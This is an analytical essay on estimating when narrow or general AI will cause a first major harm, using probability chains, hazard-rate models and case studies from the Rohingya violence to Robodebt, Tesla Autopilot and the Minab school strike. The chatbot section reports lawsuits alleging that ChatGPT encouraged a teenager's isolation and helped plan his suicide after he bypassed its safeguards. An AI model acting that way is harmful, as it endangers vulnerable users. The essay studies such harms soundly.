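A novice has a 0.1 chance of success at each of four steps. An expert has a 0.9 chance at three of the steps but only 0.01 at the fourth. For the novice, a narrow tool raises the chance at one step to 0.9, while general help raises it to 0.3 at every step. For the expert, a narrow tool raises the chance at the fourth step to 0.5, while general help raises it to 0.03 there and to 0.95 at each of the other three.

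| | No AI | Narrow tool | General help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0081 |
| Expert | 0.0073 | 0.36 | 0.026 |

General systems help novices more than narrow tools do, multiplying their chance of success by 81 rather than 9. Experts gain more from narrow tools, which multiply their chance by 50, compared with about 3.5 for general systems.

The novice's result is hard to avoid. Even a perfect tool for one step would raise his overall chance of success only tenfold, because he would still have a 0.1 chance at each of the other three. General help that raised his chance at every step from 0.1 to just 0.18 would do slightly better.

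The expert's result is less robust. He has little to gain at the three steps he is already good at, so the result depends almost entirely on which system is better at the fourth. If general help raised that step to 0.43 instead of 0.03, it would match the narrow tool. The conclusion about experts therefore holds only while specialised tools are well ahead at the hardest step, which uplift trials can measure.

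The number of people who try also matters. A novice with general help succeeds 0.81% of the time and an expert with the narrow tool 36% of the time, so 45 novices can expect as many successes as one expert. If more than 45 novices want to do harm for every expert who does, general systems could produce the first successful attack even though each novice will probably fail.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, builds more realistic chains for nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates how language models change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Weaker attackers did not consistently gain more across the nine models, although they should have if the lesson about novices carried over directly. All four factors contributed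 to the increase in risk, so the chance of success is only part of what an attacker gains.

This is weak evidence against the lesson. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine models, and a language model simulating cybersecurity experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### When the steps depend on one another

The multiplication is valid if each $p_i$ is the chance of completing a step given success at the earlier ones. But multiplying the average chance at each step, as if the steps were independent, can give the wrong answer, because success at one step is usually evidence about the person attempting the next.

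Suppose that one novice in ten is gifted and has a 0.91 chance at every step, while the other nine have 0.01. The average at each step is still 0.1. But a novice who has completed the first step is probably gifted, and has about an 83% chance at the second. Across the whole group, the chance of completing all four steps is 0.069, nearly 700 times the original figure. General help that lifts the weaker nine to 0.3 at every step raises this only to 0.076. That is an increase of about a tenth, rather than 81-fold, because most of the people who succeed didn't need the help.

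In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the SaferAI method in general terms, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also give an attacker's skill as an example of a cause that several steps share. They reduce the problem by fixing the type of attacker before asking for estimates, and by asking for each step's chance of success assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because more people may attempt an attack as its chance of success rises. General help could therefore increase the number of novices who attempt an attack, as well as assist them.

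The tool matters less if the expert has a second route past the fourth step. If that route has an independent 0.2 chance of working, he succeeds 15% of the time without AI and 44% of the time with the narrow tool. The tool then multiplies his chance by about three instead of 50. If it never turns a success into a failure, about a third of the successful attacks made with it would have happened anyway, so the tool isn't a decisive cause of that third. Without a second route, the share is 2%.

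Having one system do several steps in a row may also be an advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how firms divide work between people and AI. In the model, a person checks only the last output of a run of AI steps. Adding a neighbouring step to the run makes failure somewhat more likely, but giving that step to a person breaks the run and adds another check or more manual work. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better. The paper's data on business processes fit this, since firms use AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered. Attackers, like firms, have to check work and pass it from one step to the next, so a general system that covers neighbouring steps may be more useful to them than its performance at each step would suggest.

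### A race between two rates

To work out which harm is likely to come first, we need to know how often people try as well as how likely each attempt is to succeed. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this kind of calculation by converting the share of science students able to complete a difficult laboratory task into the yearly probability of an epidemic. In the chain model, one expert attempt with the narrow tool every 18 years would give a rate of about 2% a year. Novices with general help would need to make about six attempts a decade to give a rate of 0.5% a year. Accidents would add to both rates.

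These are hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write *n* for the rate of major harm from narrow AI and *g* for the rate from general systems, and assume for now that each harm comes from only one of the two. The chance that narrow AI comes first is

$$P(\text{narrow first}) = \int_0^\infty n(t)\,S(t)\,dt, \qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \left[n(u)+g(u)\right]du\right)$$

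$S(t)$ is the chance that neither kind of AI has done major harm by time *t*. The integral adds up, over every moment, the chance that no major harm has happened yet and that narrow AI causes it at that moment. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) gives the same formula for patients who can die of several causes. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011), a guide for medical researchers, explains the formula in two stages. The sum of the rates determines when the first event happens, and their relative size at that moment determines which kind it is.

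With constant rates, the integral reduces to $n/(n+g)$. If the rates are 2% a year for narrow AI and 0.5% a year for general systems, narrow AI has an 80% chance of causing the first harm over unlimited time. The average wait for that first harm, from either source, would be 40 years. Within the first ten years, there is an 18% chance of a first harm from narrow AI, a 4% chance of one from general systems and a 78% chance of neither.

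If *g* instead doubles every year from 0.5% while *n* stays at 2%, the general rate overtakes the narrow one after two years, and the chance that narrow AI comes first falls from 80% to about 12%. Narrow AI's initial lead matters much less than how quickly the first harm arrives.

Counting smaller harms as major makes the first major harm arrive sooner. If this raises *n* to 20% a year, while *g* still starts at 0.5% and doubles, narrow AI's chance of causing it rises to about 70%, mostly from the first five years, before *g* catches up. Leaving *g* unchanged favors narrow AI, since general systems would also do smaller harms more often. But even if the lower threshold multiplied both starting rates by ten, narrow AI's chance would be 46%, well above 12%, because the first major harm would probably occur before *g* had grown as much.

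The rate *g* cannot double forever, and after ten years it would already be about five major harms a year. Suppose instead that it doubles for a while and then stays constant, perhaps because defences improve or companies stop giving the systems more to control. The integral then has two parts, one for the years of growth and one for the constant rates afterwards.

| General rate | Narrow first, *n* = 2% | Narrow first, *n* = 20% |
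|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 80% | 98% |
| Levels off at 2% after two years | 51% | 92% |
| Levels off at 8% after four years | 24% | 82% |
| Levels off at 32% after six years | 14% | 73% |
| Never levels off | 12% | 70% |

The answer changes a great deal if the growth stops early but hardly at all if it stops late, because by the sixth year a major harm has often happened already, and if it hasn't, general systems are much more likely than narrow ones to cause it. The definition of "general" can matter just as much. If it includes only AGI, and AGI is ten years away, *g* is zero for a decade. Narrow AI then has at least an 18% chance of causing the first major harm when *n* is 2%, and at least an 86% chance when *n* is 20%, however dangerous AGI turns out to be. The answer therefore depends on forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

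The order is also a poor measure of how safe people are. Allignol and colleagues warn that a treatment can reduce the rates of two kinds of event and still make one of them more likely to come first. For example, if regulators cut *n* from 2% to 0.5% and *g* from 0.5% to 0.4%, the chance that general systems cause the first major harm rises from 20% to 44%.

### Causes that share drivers

The integral gives the right answer if *n* and *g* are the rates in the actual world, where both kinds of AI are present. But a forecaster is likely to estimate each danger separately and then combine the two as if they were independent, which is a mistake when the same conditions affect both. An arms race could put targeting software and general-purpose agents into service before anyone had tested them properly, and a weak financial regulator could miss faults in both a trading program and a chatbot.

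Statistical Horizons, a statistics website, explains the same problem with diseases. If heart disease and cancer have common risk factors that the analysis leaves out, a person's death from heart disease is evidence about their risk of cancer. Similarly, each year without a major harm from narrow systems would be some evidence that the shared conditions are less dangerous than people feared, so the estimate of *g* should fall as well. A model with two independent rates doesn't allow for that correction.

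More data on first events won't reveal whether the causes are dependent. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that for any record of which cause came first and when, some set of independent causes would produce the same record. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about each cause. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal exposed to only one of two causes has a 67% chance of surviving to age 4 (in arbitrary units), but when the causes are strongly dependent, the usual calculation puts that chance at 30%.

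Medical researchers can sometimes resolve this ambiguity with data on explanatory variables, such as a patient's age or treatment. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which such data are enough in two standard families of models. But medical researchers have data on many patients, and the first major harm from AI will happen only once. Researchers studying AI would have to compare countries or industries with different exposure to each kind of AI, and those countries and industries also affect one another.

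Narrow and general AI may also cause the first major harm together, as in the invented bank run. If 0.4 percentage points of each of the constant rates, 2% and 0.5%, refer to the same events, in which both systems are decisive, the total rate is 2.1%, not 2.5%. Narrow AI alone then causes the first major harm 76% of the time, general systems alone 5%, and both together 19%. Under the simple race, the share for general systems alone would have been 20%.

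A real estimate would need three quantities: the rate at which narrow AI causes harms above the chosen line, the same rate for general AI and how it is likely to change over the coming years, and the dependence between the two, including how often they would cause harm together. Records of smaller harms could give a rough start on the narrow rate. Uplift trials can help estimate the general rate, but only when combined with an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. The dependence is the hardest to estimate, because investigators must reconstruct individual cases and ask whether each system would have done the same damage without the other.

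## Civilian deaths and hardship: inquiries, court cases and health data

No theory predicts how often narrow and general systems do serious harm, so an estimate has to start from past harms. Outside war, the best-documented cases involve narrow systems, mostly because governments and companies adopted them earlier. Determining whether software caused deaths requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it. The people who investigated these cases did not have to make that estimate, because human rights inquiries look for crimes and judges decide whether the law allows a claim.

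### Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 security personnel. Within hours the army began "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. Soldiers shot people, burned houses and raped women and girls on a massive scale. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) calls an existing estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018.

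Ten thousand deaths falls between the lower threshold of 50 and the upper threshold of one million. The AI in question is narrow AI, the software that selects and orders the posts each Facebook user sees. It ranked posts higher if they attracted likes, comments and shares, because people who react to posts stay longer and see more advertisements.

Rohingya refugees who sued Facebook's owner, Meta, described how its software could spread hatred. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit illustrated their theory with two imaginary posts by the same user, a recipe for fish curry and a false accusation that the Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. The accusation draws angry comments and shares, so the software puts it in more people's feeds, where it draws more. The user notices and writes another. The software can do this without any information about who the Rohingya are, and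 the refugees did not claim that it favoured posts against them in particular.

A platform can also contribute to violence without ranking anything, by carrying messages and by failing to remove the worst of them. The evidence for both is strong in Myanmar, where Facebook had about 20 million users and was effectively the whole internet for most of them. The army's commander-in-chief used it to make announcements. UN investigators reported one post to the company four times because it called a human rights defender a traitor and users had replied with demands to kill him. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke no rule. A contact at the company finally had it removed, but months later the investigators found at least 16 copies. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one. Local groups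 reported at least three violent incidents afterwards, according to the UN Human Rights Council's detailed findings. People forwarded those messages to one another, so feed ranking probably had little to do with their spread.

The evidence about ranking itself is thinner. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) describes stickers that Facebook released in 2014 for users to post in reply to hateful content, with messages such as "Think before you share". The ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed the post to more people. In a 2016 study that Amnesty also quotes, the company acknowledged that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. Ortutay's *Amnesty report on Meta finds Facebook algorithm ‘proactively amplified and promoted’ anti-Rohingya* (2022) gives the most useful figure, from an internal investigation in 2020.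 Over 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned two years earlier, came from automatic suggestions after people had watched something else.

That figure shows that recommendation software can supply most of a hateful video's audience. But it covers only views of one video, three years after the massacres. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people joined in the violence, or tolerated it, because of something the software showed them.

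There is also good evidence that mass violence was possible without much help from Facebook. In 2012, two waves of attacks in Rakhine State killed 192 people by the government's count, which UN investigators thought much too low. Even that count is past 50 deaths if the two waves are treated as a single event. In 2011, Myanmar had only 0.02 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, compared with 56 in 2016. Organisers of the 2012 campaign used pamphlets, rallies, public statements and boycotts of Muslim shops, although posts about the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman reportedly spread widely too. The army had also driven out large numbers of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. In August 2017, it airlifted two infantry divisions into Rakhine before the attack that supposedly provoked its response. Generals planning an operation on that scale didn't need social media to turn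 them against the Rohingya, although a hostile public may have made it easier for them to go ahead and to recruit local men.

One or more of the UN investigators told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining" role in the violence (TIME, *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*). In their more cautious written report six months later, the investigators called the role "significant" and asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. They also complained that Facebook could not provide country-specific data on the spread of hate speech, without which such an examination would be difficult.

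Facebook then published an assessment it had commissioned and paid for from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which kept editorial control. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence, an admission about moderation. In its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR likewise blamed a minority of users who exploit the platform. BSR consulted about 60 people in Myanmar and chose to look forward, on the grounds that others had already documented the past, so its work can't settle what the ranking software did in 2017. The international law blog Opinio Juris called the result "anodyne" in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

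Amnesty went further and concluded that Facebook's algorithms and pursuit of profit "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Meta declined to comment to Amnesty, and had earlier said that litigation prevented it from giving Amnesty information about the period before 2017. In a press statement that Ortutay quotes, Meta said it supported holding Myanmar's army accountable and that local groups and the UN mission's findings guided its safety work, but it didn't answer the argument about ranking.

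On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users write, and the judges held that recommending posts is part of publishing. At that stage of a case, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding about whether Facebook caused any harm. The judges decided that Meta had made no "material contribution" to what made the posts unlawful, whereas the Californian act on frontier AI uses similar words for a contribution to deaths or damage. Two of the refugees have asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The refugees' demand for at least $150 billion is above the upper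 line, but it is not a measured loss.

Feed ranking therefore probably contributed to a harm far above the lower line. The violence of 2012 and the army's preparations are evidence against Facebook being a decisive cause, though one Rohingya refugee told Ortutay that the genocide was possible "only because of Facebook".

The case exposes a weakness in the test for decisive cause, which can exclude software that caused enough extra deaths to count as a major harm. Ranking would be decisive at the lower line only if 50 or fewer people would have died without it, which means it would have to account for at least 99.5% of 10,000 deaths. Yet if it raised the toll by only 1%, it caused about 100 deaths, twice the number that makes a harm major. Someone who counted the extra deaths, *H* − *H*₀, instead of asking which side of the line *H*₀ falls on, could reasonably say that narrow AI did its first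 major harm in Myanmar in 2017. They would still need an estimate of that difference, and none exists.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where more people used it. This link weakened during local internet failures and Facebook outages. Outages happen for reasons unrelated to a town's politics, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. However, an outage removes the entire platform, including messages and groups. To isolate the effect of the ranking software, a researcher would need the company to show posts in date order to some randomly chosen users, and then track what happened offline.

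### Automated benefit decisions

Governments have also harmed people by letting software decide who owes them money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

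When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". At the exchange rates of the time, the claims were worth roughly US$1.3 billion and the money collected was worth less than US$0.6 billion. The case therefore reaches the lower threshold only if unpaid false debts count as damage and four years of letters count as a single event.

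Automation was probably a decisive cause of Robodebt's scale. Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year, and at its height the system started about that many a week. But dividing annual income by 26 isn't AI on most definitions. The program learned nothing from data and made no predictions, and the flaw was a rule that officials chose and kept after lawyers warned them about it. If Robodebt counts as narrow AI, so does a payroll spreadsheet, and the first major harm from AI could date back to the early days of office computing.

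The deaths are harder to assess. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. The press had already reported that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter from the scheme, but that total includes every cause of death. The scheme sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people, many of them ill or poor, and a large number would have died in that period anyway. Without an estimate of that number, the total can't show whether the letters caused any deaths.

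In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model that learned from data. From 2013 the model gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a family could have to repay its entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Compensation has since cost the state billions of euros.

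The financial harm is well above the lower line, though again it did not come from a single event. The model caused less of it than the scandal's reputation suggests. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the repayment rule, which officials and judges had upheld for years, determined how much a family lost. Human fraud teams also singled out whole groups of parents without the model's help. The model seems to have contributed to the total harm, and was perhaps a decisive cause of ruin for particular families whom nobody would have investigated without their scores.

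Statistics Netherlands provided a rare test of *H*₀ in 2022, when it compared affected families with others that had been similar before the scandal. It found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely overall. Newspapers had reported that courts removed more than a thousand children from affected families, and many readers assumed that the debts were the reason. However, the authorities had tended to accuse families who were already at higher risk. The comparison can't rule out that debt led to a removal in some individual homes, but it shows that a raw count can mislead even when the wrong done to the families is beyond dispute.

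### Patients whom an algorithm missed

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and appointments. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, so they could compare the program's risk score for each patient with how sick the patient was.

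At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The designers had trained the program to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment according to illness, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training the program on a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

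This study provides the strongest causal evidence among these cases, because the researchers could change the program's target and see which patients would then have been chosen. However, they compared the program with a better one rather than with no program. Doctors choosing patients unaided might have missed many of the same people, in which case the software preserved an injustice without adding to it. The study measured illness and enrolment but not deaths, so it can't show whether the harm was large enough to count as major.

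It does show how a narrow system could cause more than 50 deaths without anyone noticing. The industry estimated that programs of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. If they wrongly denied extra care to 100,000 people a year, and one in a thousand of those people died as a result, that would be 100 deaths a year. Both numbers in this calculation, the 100,000 and the one in a thousand, are invented, but neither is far-fetched. The deaths would be spread across hundreds of hospitals, under ordinary diagnoses such as heart failure.

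### Driver assistance

When a car crashes, by contrast, police attend and the car often records what its software was doing. America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reviewed 956 reported crashes for an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part, and said the car did too little to keep drivers attentive.

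No single crash killed close to 50 people, and the reports alone can't show whether driver assistance makes driving more dangerous. Answering that would require knowing how many miles people drove with the system on and how many deaths to expect over the same miles without it. Drivers use assistance mostly on motorways, where fatal crashes per mile are less common, so a simple comparison with all driving makes the system look safer than it is. The count of crashes is also incomplete, because manufacturers learn about many of them only from cars that can send data.

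In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, while the driver was looking for his dropped phone. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million in damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The percentages divide blame and must add up to 100%, but the driver and the car could both be decisive causes of the death, like the two systems in the hypothetical bank run.

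### Deaths linked to chatbots

Chatbots are the general-purpose systems with the clearest link to civilian deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose customers talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, killed himself in February 2024. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement means that no jury weighs the evidence on whether the chatbots caused the harm.

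The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged their son's isolation and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the model had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Also in November, families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

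OpenAI's points about his earlier history and the advice to seek help both bear on *H*₀, though less conclusively than the company suggests. A boy who is already suicidal may still live if nobody encourages him, and most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. The transcripts are much better evidence than anyone has for a social media feed, because they record exactly what the model wrote and when. They can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies to a vulnerable person, but a court can only form a judgment about whether he would be alive without it, as it would if a friend had sent the same messages. In a particular case, the chatbot may well have been a decisive cause of the death. No single death comes close to the lower line, and the known cases together number far fewer than 50.

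In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimate could change as its methods changed.

OpenAI's figure measures how many people bring their despair to ChatGPT, but doesn't show whether the chatbot made it better or worse. Suicide is common enough that many users of such a popular product would die this way even if it had no influence on them. The World Health Organization counted about 727,000 suicides in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, around 74,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country, so the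 true number could be quite different, but it is certainly large. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 740 deaths a year, and it would prevent as many if it lowered the risk by 1%, perhaps by giving people something to talk to at night and persuading them to call a helpline.

A randomised trial would in principle separate these possibilities. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence on it, but the researchers had not assigned how long each person used it, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. At the world's average suicide rate, we would expect a suicide in about one in 140 trials of that size and length.

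### Deaths above the expected number

When nobody can trace individual deaths to a cause, statisticians look for them in the total. Excess mortality is the number of deaths in a period minus the number they would have expected:

$$E = D - B$$

*D* is the count from death certificates, and *B* is the baseline, estimated from earlier years. The simplest baseline is the average of the previous five years. A better one allows for a growing or ageing population, long-term trends in health, and the season, since more people die in winter. This method made it possible to measure the death toll of the Covid-19 pandemic in countries that tested few people. The World Health Organization estimated the excess for 2020 and 2021 at 14.9 million deaths, nearly three times the number that governments had attributed to the virus.

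The method works well for a pandemic because there are a huge number of excess deaths within weeks. AI's effect might be small and gradual. If chatbots, feeds or hospital software caused 3,000 more deaths a year in a country that has 3 million, total deaths would rise by only 0.1%, even though 3,000 is 60 times the lower line's figure.

Even a perfect baseline might not reveal an excess of 3,000 deaths in a country with 3 million a year. If deaths occurred independently, chance alone would make the annual total vary with a standard deviation of about √3,000,000, or 1,700. The excess would be less than two standard deviations, which is suggestive at best. Real baselines are much less accurate. In the United States, which had close to 3 million deaths a year before Covid, the total rose by about 69,000 between 2016 and 2017 without any pandemic. A baseline that was wrong by 1% would be wrong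 by 30,000 deaths, ten times the excess.

Extra deaths are easier to detect if they are concentrated in one group. About 6,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 die by suicide each year, so an additional 3,000 in that group would be a 50% increase and would be noticed. Researchers would still have to show that AI was the cause. The usual approach is to compare places or groups that got a technology at different times. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), using Facebook's gradual expansion to American universities between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their university, compared with that of students elsewhere at the same time.

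ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day, which leaves few such comparisons. The company could create some by giving a new model to randomly chosen users first and letting outside researchers link accounts to health records, with the users' consent. Without such data, researchers cannot rule out that either kind of AI has already caused more than 50 scattered deaths in a year. Narrow systems have had more years to do so, while chatbots hold longer and more personal conversations with people in distress. People will more readily recognise harm when the victims die together and the system's records survive, so the first major harm they recognise may not be the first that occurred.

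### Lives saved and lives lost

Excess mortality is a net figure, so deaths prevented offset deaths caused. If AI prevented 3,000 deaths in hospitals and caused 3,000 elsewhere, the excess would be zero. That leaves open whether a harm still counts as major when the same technology has prevented as much harm.

The evidence of benefits also has gaps. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they published the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal and explained how they built the benchmark. However, the cars had driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 or 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about 0.7 deaths over that distance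 with ordinary drivers, which is too few to measure a large reduction.

Screening has similar limits. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding a cancer earlier often saves a life, but some of the additional tumours would never have become dangerous, so it will take years of follow-up to learn how many deaths the program prevents.

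For events, the lower line should refer to gross harm, without subtracting benefits. If a software update made a fleet of driverless cars ignore red lights and 60 people died, investigators would be right to call it a major harm, even if the fleet had saved 500 lives earlier that year. Similarly, a hospital can't offset the victims of a contaminated drug with the thousands of patients it saves. Subtracting benefits would also make the first major harm almost impossible to date, because every new estimate of the benefits could disqualify an earlier disaster.

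Gross counting still uses the comparison with *H*₀, so it doesn't blame AI for every death in which it was involved. If driverless cars replaced all the human drivers in a city and 60 people died in separate crashes over a year, where 200 would have died before, the cars would not have caused a harm of 60 deaths. Some of the 60 might have survived with human drivers, and their families would have a real grievance, but nobody could identify most of them. When harm is spread over a year and a population, researchers can usually measure only the net change. A health ministry that relied on this figure should at least break it down by age, illness and income, since a program that saved 300 well-insured patients but led to the deaths of 200 poor ones would appear in the total as a benefit of 100 lives.

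## War: inquiries into strikes planned with AI

Deaths from a missile are easier to date and count than extra deaths in a country's health statistics. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about three times the number of people needed to cross the lower line. US forces were using AI to plan that day's attacks, with software that combined narrow and general-purpose AI. Officials and reporters disagree about whether the AI caused the deaths.

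### From an image to an approved target

American forces use the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data analytics company Palantir, to plan many of their strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as a partner. Democracy Now! reports that Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and that Palantir then took over.

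Planning a strike with AI takes several steps. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures for objects such as tanks and aircraft, and can compare pictures of the same place over time. A software platform combines the results with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map, which marks possible targets in one colour and schools, hospitals and other protected places in another. The platform then ranks the targets and suggests how to attack each one, including which munitions and how much fuel to use. A person is supposed to check the result at every step.

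| Step | What the software does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Picks out objects and changes in images | Imagery specialists |
| Merging | Puts several kinds of intelligence on one map | Intelligence staff |
| Ranking | Suggests targets and orders them by importance | Targeting specialists and military lawyers |
| Planning | Matches each target with weapons and aircraft | Planners, then the commander who approves the attack |

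Of these functions, image recognition has been the weakest for which figures exist. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was about 25% accurate in real conditions, though it reported 90% confidence. These figures predate the war in Iran by at least two years, so the models in use by then may have been better.

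The human checks have gaps too. Under American doctrine, the process for verifying the intelligence behind a target is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But it remains unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, used the process beforehand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the newspaper's findings.

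### The strike on the Minab school

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182, partly because sources interpret the number 168 differently. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as Iranian state media's count of everyone killed, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives it as the number of children and adds 14 teachers. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in another city, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. Even the lowest toll is far above 50, so the harm was major whichever count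 is correct.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. American databases still classed the building as military, although the site had changed a decade earlier. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had its own website.

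An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that the targeting images were seven years old, but their age can't be the whole explanation. Images from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the pitch, so either nobody looked at them closely or nobody doubted the label.

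### Blaming people and blaming software

The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the missile was American. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime".

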